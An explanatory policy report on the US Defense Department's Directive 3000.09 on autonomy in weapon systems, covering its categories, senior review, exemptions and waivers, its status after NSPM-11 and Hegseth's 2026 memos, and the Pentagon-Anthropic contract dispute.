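# DoD Directive 3000.09 on Autonomy in Weapon Systems Since 2025: Status and Application

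## What does the directive require, and which weapons does it cover?

DoD Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", is the US Department of Defense's internal policy on weapons that can choose and attack targets with little or no further input from a person. It sorts weapons by how much the operator decides, sets design and testing rules for all of them, and requires senior officials to approve certain ones before development and again before use. The department first issued the directive in November 2012. A revision, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023, and President Trump ordered an update in June 2026. US policy does not prohibit developing or using autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out, although press accounts sometimes describe the directive as a ban.

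### What a DoD directive is

A directive is an order from the top of the Pentagon to everyone beneath it. The rulebook for such documents is *DoW Issuances Program* (2026), whose title uses "Department of War", the Pentagon's secondary name since September 2025. It reserves directives, other than office charters, for matters that the Secretary or Deputy Secretary oversees directly, and only those two officials can sign one. Directives bind the military services, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands that run operations, and the defense agencies. They do not bind the public or the rest of the government, which would require a published regulation. Directive 3000.09 therefore does not apply to an autonomous drone that a company builds with its own money until the Pentagon wants to develop or field it.

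Because a directive is not a statute, the Pentagon's leaders can rewrite it without a vote in Congress, although Congress has attached some reporting duties. Ordinarily, offices with a stake comment on a draft, lawyers check it, and the Secretary or Deputy Secretary signs it. Pentagon rules allot at least 160 working days for a full reissue and 98 for a substantive change to less than a quarter of the text, with a faster track for priorities set by the President or the Secretary. The Secretary or the deputy can also make policy outside this process by signing a memorandum. The public cannot read such memorandums on the Pentagon's website, and an office that wants to release one needs special clearance. Someone who reads only the published directive could therefore miss a memorandum that changes how the Pentagon applies it.

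Officials are supposed to update or cancel each directive within ten years, but it stays in effect if they miss the deadline. Defense Department rules also limit directives like this one to 12 pages and bar procedures from them. The 2023 directive is about twice that long, and much of it is procedure. If a new version follows those rules, the review steps may well move into an instruction, a lower-ranking document that an under secretary can sign and later change.

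### The 2012 original and the 2023 revision

Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter signed the first version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), which people inside and outside the Pentagon misread. The policy analyst Lauren Kahn's *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (2023) recounts that Human Rights Watch took the ten-year renewal rule for a moratorium on fully autonomous weapons, while some Pentagon leaders treated the review as a bureaucratic barrier to building them. The ten-year mark was one reason for the revision that Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved; the Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* also cites changes in the department and in the world. Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, told reporters that the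 revision was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense's *DoD's update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI's 'dramatic' future role*. The revision added rules for weapons that use AI, created a working group to support the reviewers, and made explicit that adding autonomy to an old weapon requires a review.

The two texts mostly support Horowitz, but some of the smaller edits matter. The 2012 directive required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that they would not select new targets by themselves if the communications link failed. The 2023 directive omits this rule. A weapon that its developers intend to select new targets by itself after losing the link would now count as autonomous and so, in most cases, go to senior review. Dropping the rule may therefore weaken the safeguard only slightly in practice, although the directive now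 deals with such weapons through classification rather than prohibiting them.

### Three categories of weapon

Under the 2023 directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, once switched on, it can select and attack targets without further operator input. Selecting means identifying the individual target, or the specific group of targets, to attack.

Operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems are a subset of these. They still select targets and fire on their own, but a person can stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage, even if the weapon malfunctions.

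A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets or target groups that an operator has selected. It may also detect and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has chosen, time the shot, and steer itself to impact. "Fire and forget" missiles also qualify, including those that lock on only after launch, if crews follow tactics that make it likely the seeker will find only the chosen target when it switches on.

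The Congressional Research Service matches these categories to the popular phrases "human out of the loop", "on the loop" and "in the loop", which the directive's rules do not use.

Under the directive's glossary, an operator can "select" a specific target group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general class or type of target, such as a model of tank. The glossary settles this second point, though Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) treats it as something the examples merely suggest. The article does identify a real gap. Suppose a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter to seek cover before the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt for single tanks in the area, the definition doesn't settle whether they are still attacking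 the group the commander selected, and therefore whether the swarm is semi-autonomous or autonomous.

The directive classifies weapons by intended use as well as capability. A semi-autonomous weapon is one that the Pentagon intends to engage only operator-selected targets, so two identical drones could fall into different categories. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the defense company Anduril that can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final call on each target, which would make the Altius semi-autonomous in use. A weapon with both an autonomous and a semi-autonomous mode counts as autonomous for the purposes of review, and combatant commanders need approval before using or modifying an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside its exemption. As worded, however, the directive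 does not require senior review of a weapon whose software could select targets, as long as it has no mode that anyone officially plans to use that way.

### What the directive leaves out

Some things fall outside the directive altogether, so that neither the review nor the testing and design rules in it apply to them:

- cyber capabilities, however autonomous
- unarmed platforms, with or without a crew
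- unguided munitions
- munitions that the operator steers by hand, for instance with a laser or a wire
- mines
- unexploded ordnance
- autonomous systems that are not weapon systems

The last item is the widest. Software that sifts intelligence and proposes targets to a commander is not a weapon system, so on an ordinary reading the directive does not cover it, even if the commander then strikes a proposed target. According to Just Security, this limit is coming under pressure because AI now does or advises on work before and after a weapon fires, and it is unclear where software that plans and carries out several steps of an operation would fit. Other Pentagon rules may still apply to such software.

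### The senior review, step by step

The military service or agency that wants the weapon starts the process. If it is unsure whether the weapon needs review, it can ask the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, whose members come from the policy, acquisition, research, legal, testing and AI offices and from the Joint Staff. If the weapon does need review, the service or agency sends a request to the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy. The working group, which has no vote, then gathers the information and raises problems. Horowitz told Breaking Defense that it puts the paper package together. Three senior officials decide at each stage, and all three must approve.

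| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under Secretary for Policy, Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under Secretary for Policy, Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgment | The design allows appropriate levels of it | Demonstrations of the weapon, its controls, doctrine and training show that people can exercise it and follow the law of war |
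| Time and place | The weapon keeps to the period and area its users intend, or else stops or asks the operator | No separate item |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and the planned use account for it | No separate item |
| Safety and security | The design minimizes failures and their consequences | Protections are in place, along with monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist for tests in realistic conditions | Tests have assessed performance and shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behavior |
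| Training and controls | No separate item | Operators have adequate training and controls they can readily understand |
| AI, if any | Plans exist to follow the Pentagon's AI principles | Use of the AI will follow them |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A legal review is complete |

If the officials refuse, the service may not develop or field the weapon. The 2023 directive sets no deadline for the officials and does not require them to publish their decisions.

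The first review comes before formal development. For the largest programs, that begins at "Milestone B", the decision that starts full engineering work; for others, it begins after a preliminary design review. Research and early prototypes can therefore go ahead without senior approval. The second review comes before fielding, which means making a weapon available for operational use rather than for tests, exercises or experiments. This definition covers every acquisition route, including prototypes, so a service cannot avoid the second review by calling a weapon in combat use a prototype.

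A weapon that the Pentagon both develops and fields needs both approvals. The directive's wording implies that a weapon the Pentagon buys finished from a company might need only the second. In that case, senior officials would not review the risk to non-targets separately, though the legal review and the law-of-war check would partly cover it.

A new version of an approved weapon goes through both stages again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Deciding whether a change is that substantial takes judgment, and for weapons that get new software every few weeks, this may be the most important judgment in the process.

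The Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", which the directive does not define. The 2023 revision loosened the waiver rules more than the official description would suggest. The 2012 directive had three officials make the request and did not allow the legal review to be waived. Now any one of four officials may request a waiver, and it can cover everything in the review section, including the legal review. Weapons must still undergo legal review, because another paragraph of the directive and other Pentagon directives separately require the services to conduct one. The waiver power does not extend to the testing standards or the human-judgment clause. A recent law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of waivers.

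### Which weapons are exempt from senior review

The 2023 directive exempts four kinds of weapon from senior review:

- **Semi-autonomous weapons** with no mode in which anyone intends them to work autonomously. They may use lethal force, and against people as well as equipment.
- **Defenses for places and vehicles with people in them.** The weapon must be operator-supervised and select only materiel (equipment, as opposed to people). It must also serve local defense against attacks that come too fast or in too great a number for slower responses. It may protect a fixed installation or a crewed platform such as a ship, and it may be part of a network, standing some way off from what it protects.
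- **Defenses for uncrewed vehicles and vessels** on operational deployment. These too must be operator-supervised and select only materiel.
- **Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force** against materiel. The 2012 text mentioned some forms of electronic attack as an example.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles and the allowance for networked defense are both new since 2012. The uncrewed-vehicle exemption is worded more loosely than the one for crewed platforms because it does not mention local defense or fast and massed attacks. Read literally, it lets an operator-supervised gun defend a drone boat against any materiel threat, fast or slow.

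Human supervision alone does not exempt a weapon from senior review. An attack drone that picks its own targets while a person watches, ready to abort the attack, still needs that review because it does not defend anything in the sense of these paragraphs.

In practice, the service that wants the weapon initially decides whether an exemption applies, because it has to submit weapons for review. The working group advises on request. The under secretary for acquisition must ensure that Pentagon guidance requires a written record of the decision before development and again before fielding. But no senior official has to check that record, so a service could misread an exemption or interpret it broadly without any of the reviewers finding out.

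### Testing standards for every covered weapon

Weapons exempt from review by senior officials must still meet the directive's other requirements. All autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that the directive covers must go through "rigorous" verification and validation of hardware and software, followed by realistic developmental and operational testing. Developmental testing checks whether the engineering works, while operational testing checks whether troops can use the weapon effectively in conditions like those of combat. These requirements apply regardless of a program's acquisition route or whether the Pentagon's central test offices oversee it.

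Testing must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures, that it will finish its engagements within the time and area its commander intends or else break off or ask the operator, and that it is robust enough to keep failures rare and limit their consequences. Testers must also check its resistance to cyberattack and look for unanticipated emergent behavior, which nobody designed and which appears only when the parts interact with each other or the real world. If the weapon uses AI, they must check that the AI is robust and that engineers can quickly reprogram it on new data.

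The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees the standards for realistic testing and judges whether programs under DOT&E oversight have met them. The 2012 directive automatically required changes made after the initial operational test to be tested again to confirm that safety features still work. The 2023 directive requires this retesting "as directed by the DOT&E", so it depends more on that office's initiative and staffing.

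The directive sets no numerical limits, such as a maximum rate of wrong targets or a minimum number of test runs. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing the setting of thresholds for risk and reliability. The 2023 wording is also slightly softer than the 2012 wording, which said the measures should "ensure" good performance rather than provide confidence in it. The glossary defines minimizing failure as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still completing the mission.

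### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's best-known sentence requires that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This requirement applies to every covered weapon, exempt or not.

The U.S. government explains "appropriate" most fully in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a working paper for UN talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons. The paper describes "appropriate" as a flexible term because no single level of human judgment suits every weapon, kind of warfare or function within a weapon. Sometimes less human involvement is better. The paper's example is automatic defense against incoming missiles, where a machine reacts faster and more accurately than a human gunner could.

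The paper also distinguishes judgment from control. An operator who reflexively presses a button to approve each strike a machine recommends has full control but exercises almost no judgment. Automation can take over routine work and give the operator more time to understand the situation. It can also take control away and still serve the person's intention, as when an Air Force system takes over an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and then returns control to the pilot. On this view, the human decision may come well before the shot, when a commander decides where to send a weapon, for how long and against what. The paper acknowledges that the policy deliberately permits weapons that make targeting "decisions" of their own.

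Critics often complain that the directive's standard for human judgment is so vague that it could permit anything. Just Security notes that the standard has no agreed definition and that American diplomats described the vagueness as deliberate in 2016. The complaint has some merit, because nobody outside the Pentagon could tell from the wording alone how much judgment is enough for, say, a swarm of attack drones. But a fixed rule that a person must approve every shot would either outlaw missile defenses that navies have relied on for decades or leave their crews pressing buttons by reflex, which the 2018 paper warns about.

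The directive also sets more concrete rules to support the clause. Controls must be understandable to trained operators, show what the weapon is doing, and give clear ways to switch functions on and off. The services must certify that operators have been trained to exercise judgment. The 2018 paper explains the emphasis on training by citing accidents, including cases in which Patriot air-defense missiles shot down friendly aircraft. Studies of such failures often traced them to operator error. Those who order or carry out an attack must use the weapon with appropriate care and obey the law of war. If the weapon uses AI, the Pentagon's 2020 AI principles also apply. One of them requires that people be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

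### Three weapons under the rules

When a helicopter crew fires a missile at a tank the gunner has picked out, the missile is semi-autonomous because the operator selected the target, however sophisticated the homing. The United States gives the Hellfire and the Javelin as examples of missiles that home in by themselves on targets a person has identified. Such a missile has no autonomous mode, so it needs no senior review, but it still has to pass the ordinary acquisition approvals, the legal review and the testing.

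A warship's defensive gun in automatic mode, such as the Phalanx, detects an incoming missile and fires at it without waiting for human approval. The gun meets the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon because no one selected that missile, and the crew did not know of it when they switched the gun on. It is exempt from senior review because it meets each condition of the exemption for crewed platforms: sailors can watch it and stop it, it fires at materiel, and it protects a ship with people aboard from an attack that leaves no time to deliberate. The exemption would not apply if the crew could not halt an engagement or if the navy wanted the gun to target people. If the ship had no crew, the separate exemption for uncrewed vessels would apply instead.

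The last weapon is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. Its operator launches it toward a district where enemy armor may be hiding and sets it to attack any tank of a certain model. Under the directive's glossary, a type of vehicle is not a specific target group, so the munition selects the target and the weapon is autonomous. No exemption applies, because it attacks rather than defends and its force is lethal. It needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding, unless the Deputy Secretary waives the requirement. A video link and an abort button would make it operator-supervised, but it would still need this review. It would not need the review if the operator had to confirm each tank before the dive and the weapon had no other mode, because the operator would then be selecting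 the target and the weapon would be semi-autonomous.

The gun and the loitering munition choose targets in similar ways. Both fit a use that *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) describes, in which a weapon selects and engages specific targets that the operator did not know about when activating it. The gun is exempt from senior review and the loitering munition must undergo it twice because the two weapons have different purposes.

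Some older weapons make it harder to distinguish missiles from loitering munitions. The 2018 paper mentions the HARM, an anti-radar missile, and the SMArt 155 artillery shell, which detect preprogrammed categories of target and then guide themselves in, much as a loitering munition does. Such weapons can still count as semi-autonomous under the allowance for homing munitions that lock on after launch. If the crew fires at a known radar or column of vehicles, and the seeker searches a small area for a short time, it will probably find only what the crew meant to hit. That argument weakens as the search gets longer or the area gets wider, but the directive does not specify the time or area at which it fails.

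## Is the 2023 text still in force?

The 2023 text is probably still in force. President Trump gave the Pentagon until about 3 September 2026 to issue an update, but searches of the news and the web on 6 December 2026 found no report of one, and no known public document has cancelled the directive. It is harder to tell how much the directive still constrains anyone, because in January 2026 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a board that can waive the Pentagon's internal requirements, and the order's wording is broad enough to cover the directive.

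### January 2025 to March 2026

Pentagon directives do not lapse when a new president takes office, so the 2023 directive remained in force when the second Trump administration began in January 2025. For more than a year, the administration pushed the military to adopt AI faster without changing the directive. Congress assumed that the directive or a successor would remain in place. The defense authorization act of December 2025 requires the Pentagon to report any waiver under Directive 3000.09 "or any successor directive", according to the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies.

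The clearest dated confirmation that the 2023 text is still in force is a Congressional Research Service primer of 26 March 2026. It dates the latest revision to January 2023 and presents the senior review, the testing rules and the human-judgment clause as current policy. The Pentagon must notify Congress of any change to the directive within 30 days, so the service, which works for Congress, was fairly well placed to learn of one.

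By then the directive's vocabulary had spread well beyond specialists because of a contract dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon took coercive measures against Anthropic in February and March, after the company rejected changes that removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The dispute did not change the directive, but it probably explains some of the language about suppliers in the memorandum that Trump signed in June.

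### What NSPM-11 orders

Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It covers AI across the military and the intelligence agencies, and only one sentence, section 3(a), deals with the directive. That sentence gives the Secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update and requires an annual review to keep up with the "rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems". It also requires the Pentagon to adopt AI deliberately and in ways that respect the chain of command and operational authorities, and the policy to stay consistent with section 2 of the memorandum.

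Section 3(a) does not identify any rule in the 2023 directive that has to change. It does not mention senior review, exemptions, waivers or human judgment. Officials drafting the update would have to work out the changes from section 2, which has four parts. Two hardly bear on the directive. "Adaptation" concerns the use of commercial and open-source AI, and "accountability" mostly concerns censorship, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy. The two relevant parts, "adoption" and "assurance", are in tension.

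| Policy in NSPM-11 | Closest rule in the 2023 directive | Possible effect on an update |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption: eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" | Senior review before development and before fielding | Wider exemptions, fewer approvers, or time limits for decisions |
| Assurance: AI must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" | Rules on minimizing failures and on controls that operators can understand | Little change, or a stricter rule on monitoring weapons in use |
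| Assurance: rigorous measures, including testing, evaluation, validation and verification | Testing standards for every covered weapon | The basic duty stays, but NSPM-11 does not fix how much testing is enough |
| Assurance: no company may be able to disable AI that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval | None | A new rule for suppliers |

NSPM-11's assurance language requires testing but does not mention approval by senior officials. A new directive could therefore abolish senior review and still comply with the memorandum as written, if it kept rigorous testing. Whether senior review survives depends on whether Hegseth considers it an "unnecessary" barrier, and the memorandum does not define "unnecessary".

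NSPM-11 could make the directive stricter in one respect. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Under the 2023 directive, senior officials can approve a weapon whose operator cannot stop an engagement once it begins. Such a weapon would not meet the definition if corrective action means stopping it in flight. But if fixing the software after the mission is enough, the definition adds very little, because the 2023 directive already requires evidence that engineers can reprogram a weapon quickly.

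The memorandum also sets a 90-day deadline for a classified annex on "sensitive national security issues". That annex, like the one to Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026, could contain instructions about autonomous weapons that the public will never see. Another provision gives the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until about 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security. The directive's update was therefore due a month before the testing methods, which might have been useful in drafting it.

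Finally, section 3(f) "rescinds and replaces" National Security Memorandum 25, together with "associated guidance". That memorandum, archived by AGORA as *National Security Memorandum on AI*, was the Biden administration's general policy on AI in national security, dating from October 2024. The "associated guidance" almost certainly does not include Directive 3000.09. The directive is 21 months older than the memorandum, and the order to update it would make no sense if another paragraph of the same document had abolished it. If anything, the rescission supports the view that the directive survived, because the drafters of NSPM-11 wrote "rescinds" for the memorandum but only "update" for the directive.

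### The update's status in December 2026

After June, the Pentagon and outside observers continued to treat the 2023 directive as current. A Defense Department official cited it as existing policy in a statement for NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, published about a week after a senator wrote to Hegseth about the update on 12 June. The official described the directive as keeping a human in the loop, which is not its standard. On 24 July, Just Security described the update as still pending. On 2 December, three months after the deadline, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) described the Pentagon's latest plans for autonomous forces in some detail without mentioning a new directive.

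The lack of an announced revision is only limited evidence that the 2023 text is still in force. The Department of Defense announced the January 2023 revision in a press release, so one would expect public notice of another, but the present leadership may not follow that precedent. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* describes the department as largely unforthcoming about how it applies the directive. The Department of War's staff guide, *Processing DoW Issuances*, shows that the Pentagon keeps directives on a classified website as well as a public one, so Hegseth could have signed a version that the public cannot read. The defense committees in Congress should have received notice of any such change within 30 days, which makes complete secrecy unlikely, but the press may not have been told.

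A public version of the update would normally appear in *DoW Issuances*, the Department of War's official list of directives, possibly as "DoW Directive 3000.09" instead of "DoD Directive 3000.09". The list already uses the prefix "DoWD" for a civilian personnel directive that the Pentagon changed in March 2026, but still uses "DoDD" for directives that have not changed recently.

A delay would not be surprising. Ninety days from 5 June contained about 62 working days, well short of the Pentagon's ordinary timetable for revising a directive. If work began on the first working day after Trump signed and went at the ordinary pace, a limited change would be ready in late October 2026 and a full reissue in late January 2027. This update should qualify for the faster track. Still, the absence of a text in early December is as consistent with ordinary slowness as with a decision to drop the project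 or a dispute over its content.

The Pentagon has since created another reason to revise the directive. On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters. According to Vincent, a memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for its initial operations and calls for talks with Congress by the end of 2026 about giving it powers to buy equipment, as the services have. The 2023 directive explicitly requires the services, the defense agencies and only one combatant command, Special Operations Command, to submit weapons for senior review. The basic rule would still apply to the new command's weapons, because the directive binds every part of the department, but no one at the command would be explicitly required to submit them.

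### Why the old text survives a missed deadline

NSPM-11 orders the Secretary to act but does not itself amend the directive, and it specifies no consequence if he acts late. A clause at the end rules out lawsuits based on the memorandum, so outsiders could not sue to force the Pentagon to publish an update. The 2023 directive applies whether the president presses Hegseth for an update or accepts the delay.

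The directive has no expiry date, and the ten-year rule does not end a directive automatically. Human Rights Watch (2023) read too much into that rule when it described the directive as valid for up to ten years, which would take it to January 2033. A directive normally ends when a new version replaces it. The first page of the 2023 text lists the November 2012 version under the heading "Reissues and Cancels", and a new version would presumably cancel the 2023 text in the same way. The Pentagon could also cancel the directive without replacing it, but its staff guide requires cancellations, like revisions, to follow set procedures.

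The directive was therefore still in force in September 2026. A program manager who stopped sending weapons for review that month, believing the directive was out of date, would have been violating it unless someone with authority had waived the requirement.

### Can another order override the directive?

Even if the text remains in force, another order could exempt particular weapons from it. The directive itself allows the Deputy Secretary to grant a waiver for urgent military need. Since January 2026, it has been unclear whether Hegseth has added a second way to exempt weapons.

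His AI strategy memo of 9 January, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), tells the military to become an "AI-first" force. It calls for a wartime approach to "blockers", among which it lists data sharing, authorizations to operate (the security approvals that software needs before it can run on military networks), "test and evaluation and certification", contracting, hiring, and "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". It also instructs the under secretary for research and engineering to set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can "waive non-statutory requirements" and escalate other obstacles for quick decisions.

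Read literally, this language covers senior review. Congress has never required the review by law, and the review slows fielding. The list of blockers includes certification and testing, which are the requirements most similar to it. Hegseth also outranks the deputy secretary who signed the directive, and his memo is more recent.

There are decent arguments on the other side:

- The memo never names Directive 3000.09, and one would expect an order to set aside the Pentagon's best-known rule on autonomous weapons to mention it.
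- The directive has its own waiver procedure, and lawyers usually presume that a general rule leaves a specific one intact unless it clearly replaces it.
- Most of the surrounding passage concerns software, data and contracts, so "non-statutory requirements" may mean only requirements of that kind.
- The under secretary for research and engineering has no vote on fielding. If the board could waive senior review, that official's board could cancel a veto that belongs to the under secretary for policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs.

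The last of these seems the strongest, because it would be odd to grant so much power without mentioning it. But the memo as a whole favors speed over procedure so heavily that an official could defend using the board this way. Hegseth described the arrangement in a speech as a "barrier removal SWAT team", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, and said it could take problems to the Deputy Secretary. This suggests that the board could more safely refer a delayed weapon to the deputy, who could then sign a waiver under the directive's terms.

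The choice of route could affect whether Congress must be notified. The reporting law requires notice of any waiver "under" Directive 3000.09, which clearly covers a waiver the deputy signs under the directive. If the board instead excused a weapon under Hegseth's memo, Pentagon lawyers could argue that this was not a waiver under the directive and that Congress had no right to notice. The wording leaves room for that argument, though it is weak.

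Officials can also change what the directive requires by changing the documents it relies on. The 2023 directive makes AI in weapons subject to the Pentagon's 2020 AI ethical principles and to a later plan for putting them into practice, the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway. It also leaves the definition of "robust AI" to that plan. Hegseth's memo has a section on "Responsible AI" headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", and it directs the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the memo. That office cannot rewrite the directive, but it issues the guidance on how to test AI in autonomous weapons. If it relaxed that guidance, or if the Pentagon withdrew the implementation plan, the standards would drop without any change to the directive's text.

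Hegseth has continued to use memos to change how the Pentagon approves weapons. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that in November 2026 he issued new guidance, and then a corrected copy, meant to speed up the buying and fielding of weapons that shoot down drones. Because of such memos, the fact that the directive has not changed is weaker evidence than it was in 2023 that practice has not changed.

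### Loosening or routine maintenance?

Commentators disagreed about NSPM-11 within days. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, criticized the memorandum in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) and dismissed its language on constitutional rights and privacy as lip service. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned clients in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) that the update could "radically" change how the United States approaches warfare with AI. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) worried about how a hasty revision would affect the safety of American troops and allies.

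Others saw the update as modernization. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the memorandum as a way to get better AI to the military while "ensuring their responsible use". Giovanni Rocco, in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, welcomed the order to update the directive as part of a broader effort to bring military AI policy up to date. Just Security saw it as a chance to clarify definitions in a basically sound directive. Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision and has no obvious reason to defend the Trump administration, told NOTUS that the current text was meant to adapt to new technology. He said updates to it were not a great concern because the military would put reliability first in the weapons it deploys. Commanders do have a strong interest in weapons that don't hit their own side, but that interest does less to protect civilians or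 to preserve a review by officials in Washington.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, two experts found both strengths and gaps in the memo and discussed what Congress should do next. An update could also widen the directive, a possibility neither camp dwells on. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that the Pentagon should treat the chain of software that finds targets and directs attacks as a weapon system in its own right. The 2023 directive leaves out most of that software. If the Pentagon accepted the proposal, the memorandum that critics read as deregulation would lead to rules for many more systems.

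The wording of NSPM-11 can support either loosening the directive or tidying it up, so the best clue to the outcome is the record of Hegseth, who has to carry it out. His January memo told the Pentagon to accept that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Given that view and his instructions to remove unnecessary barriers, he will probably scrutinize the directive's review, which requires three senior signatures twice and has no deadline. Some loosening of the review therefore seems more likely than not. The testing rules are better protected, at least on paper, because NSPM-11 itself calls for rigorous testing.

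The annual review may matter more than the first update. CSIS notes that the directive has never had a fixed revision cycle before. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology can be out of date six months after it is finished. Frequent review would let the Pentagon correct a bad rule, or close a gap like the one for the planned drone command, without waiting a decade. It would also let officials relax the directive gradually, through edits too small to draw the attention a single rewrite would.

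## Does US policy still require human judgment over the use of force?

US policy still formally requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, under a clause in the 2023 directive. Some Pentagon officials describe this clause as a guarantee that a person approves each strike, but it has never guaranteed that. It also does not clearly cover the software that proposes targets to commanders, which the military used heavily in the 2026 war with Iran.

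### What officials have said

Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US forces in the Middle East, said on 11 March 2026 that humans always make the final decisions on what to shoot, according to *Beyond Targeting*, a study from CSET, a Georgetown University research center. Defense Daily's *Military Personnel Must Retain Targeting Decision Go Or No Go, Vance Says* reports that Vice President J.D. Vance told the Air Force Academy's 2026 graduating class that military personnel must keep the final say when AI helps with targeting. Cooper's description of practice and Vance's view of what should happen are both compatible with a policy that also permits autonomous weapons.

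During the dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote on X on 26 February 2026 that the department had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). That is wrong under the directive's definition, because warships already carry automatic guns such as the Phalanx. Parnell presumably meant attack weapons that work without a person. Even then, he was stating an intention, while the directive sets out how such weapons can be approved. According to CSIS, Hegseth told Congress on 29 April that the Pentagon would soon announce a command for "autonomous warfare". That doesn't flatly contradict Parnell, because a drone can fly itself and still leave the choice of target to a person.

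An older official position fits the text better. According to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials have not confirmed whether the United States is developing lethal autonomous weapons, but they have said that it may have to if its competitors do. Russia may already have done so. Ukrainian intelligence says that Russia deployed an autonomous loitering munition, the V2U, in February 2025, according to Just Security. At the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the United States has declined to support a ban. It argued in a 2018 paper that automated target selection can make strikes more accurate and reduce harm to civilians.

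In June 2026 a Defense Department official told NOTUS that, under Directive 3000.09, "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. This contradicts the directive, which defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and engage targets without a human in the loop. Even operator-supervised weapons "can select and engage targets without further operator input after activation", as quoted in Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) states that the human-judgment requirement does not mean that such weapons operate with a human in the loop. If the official were right, no weapon would count as autonomous under the directive, and its senior review would have no purpose.

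The directive requires human decisions such as whether to switch a weapon on. The statement could be defended if "in the loop" meant only that someone made such a decision. But a soldier also decides where to lay a land mine, and few people would say a mine has a human in the loop.

The official had better support for saying that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, described the standard more accurately than the Pentagon did. He told Task & Purpose that what matters is whether commanders and operators "retain appropriate human judgment over the use of force". The difference matters because a member of Congress who believes the directive already always requires a human in the loop has little reason to write that rule into law.

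### What Anthropic refused

In early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over whether the company's AI model, Claude, could be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic later asked how the military was using Claude, and officials began to worry that the company might try to restrict that use. The Pentagon then asked AI companies to allow the use of their models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic was reportedly willing to adapt its usage policies but refused to allow those two uses.

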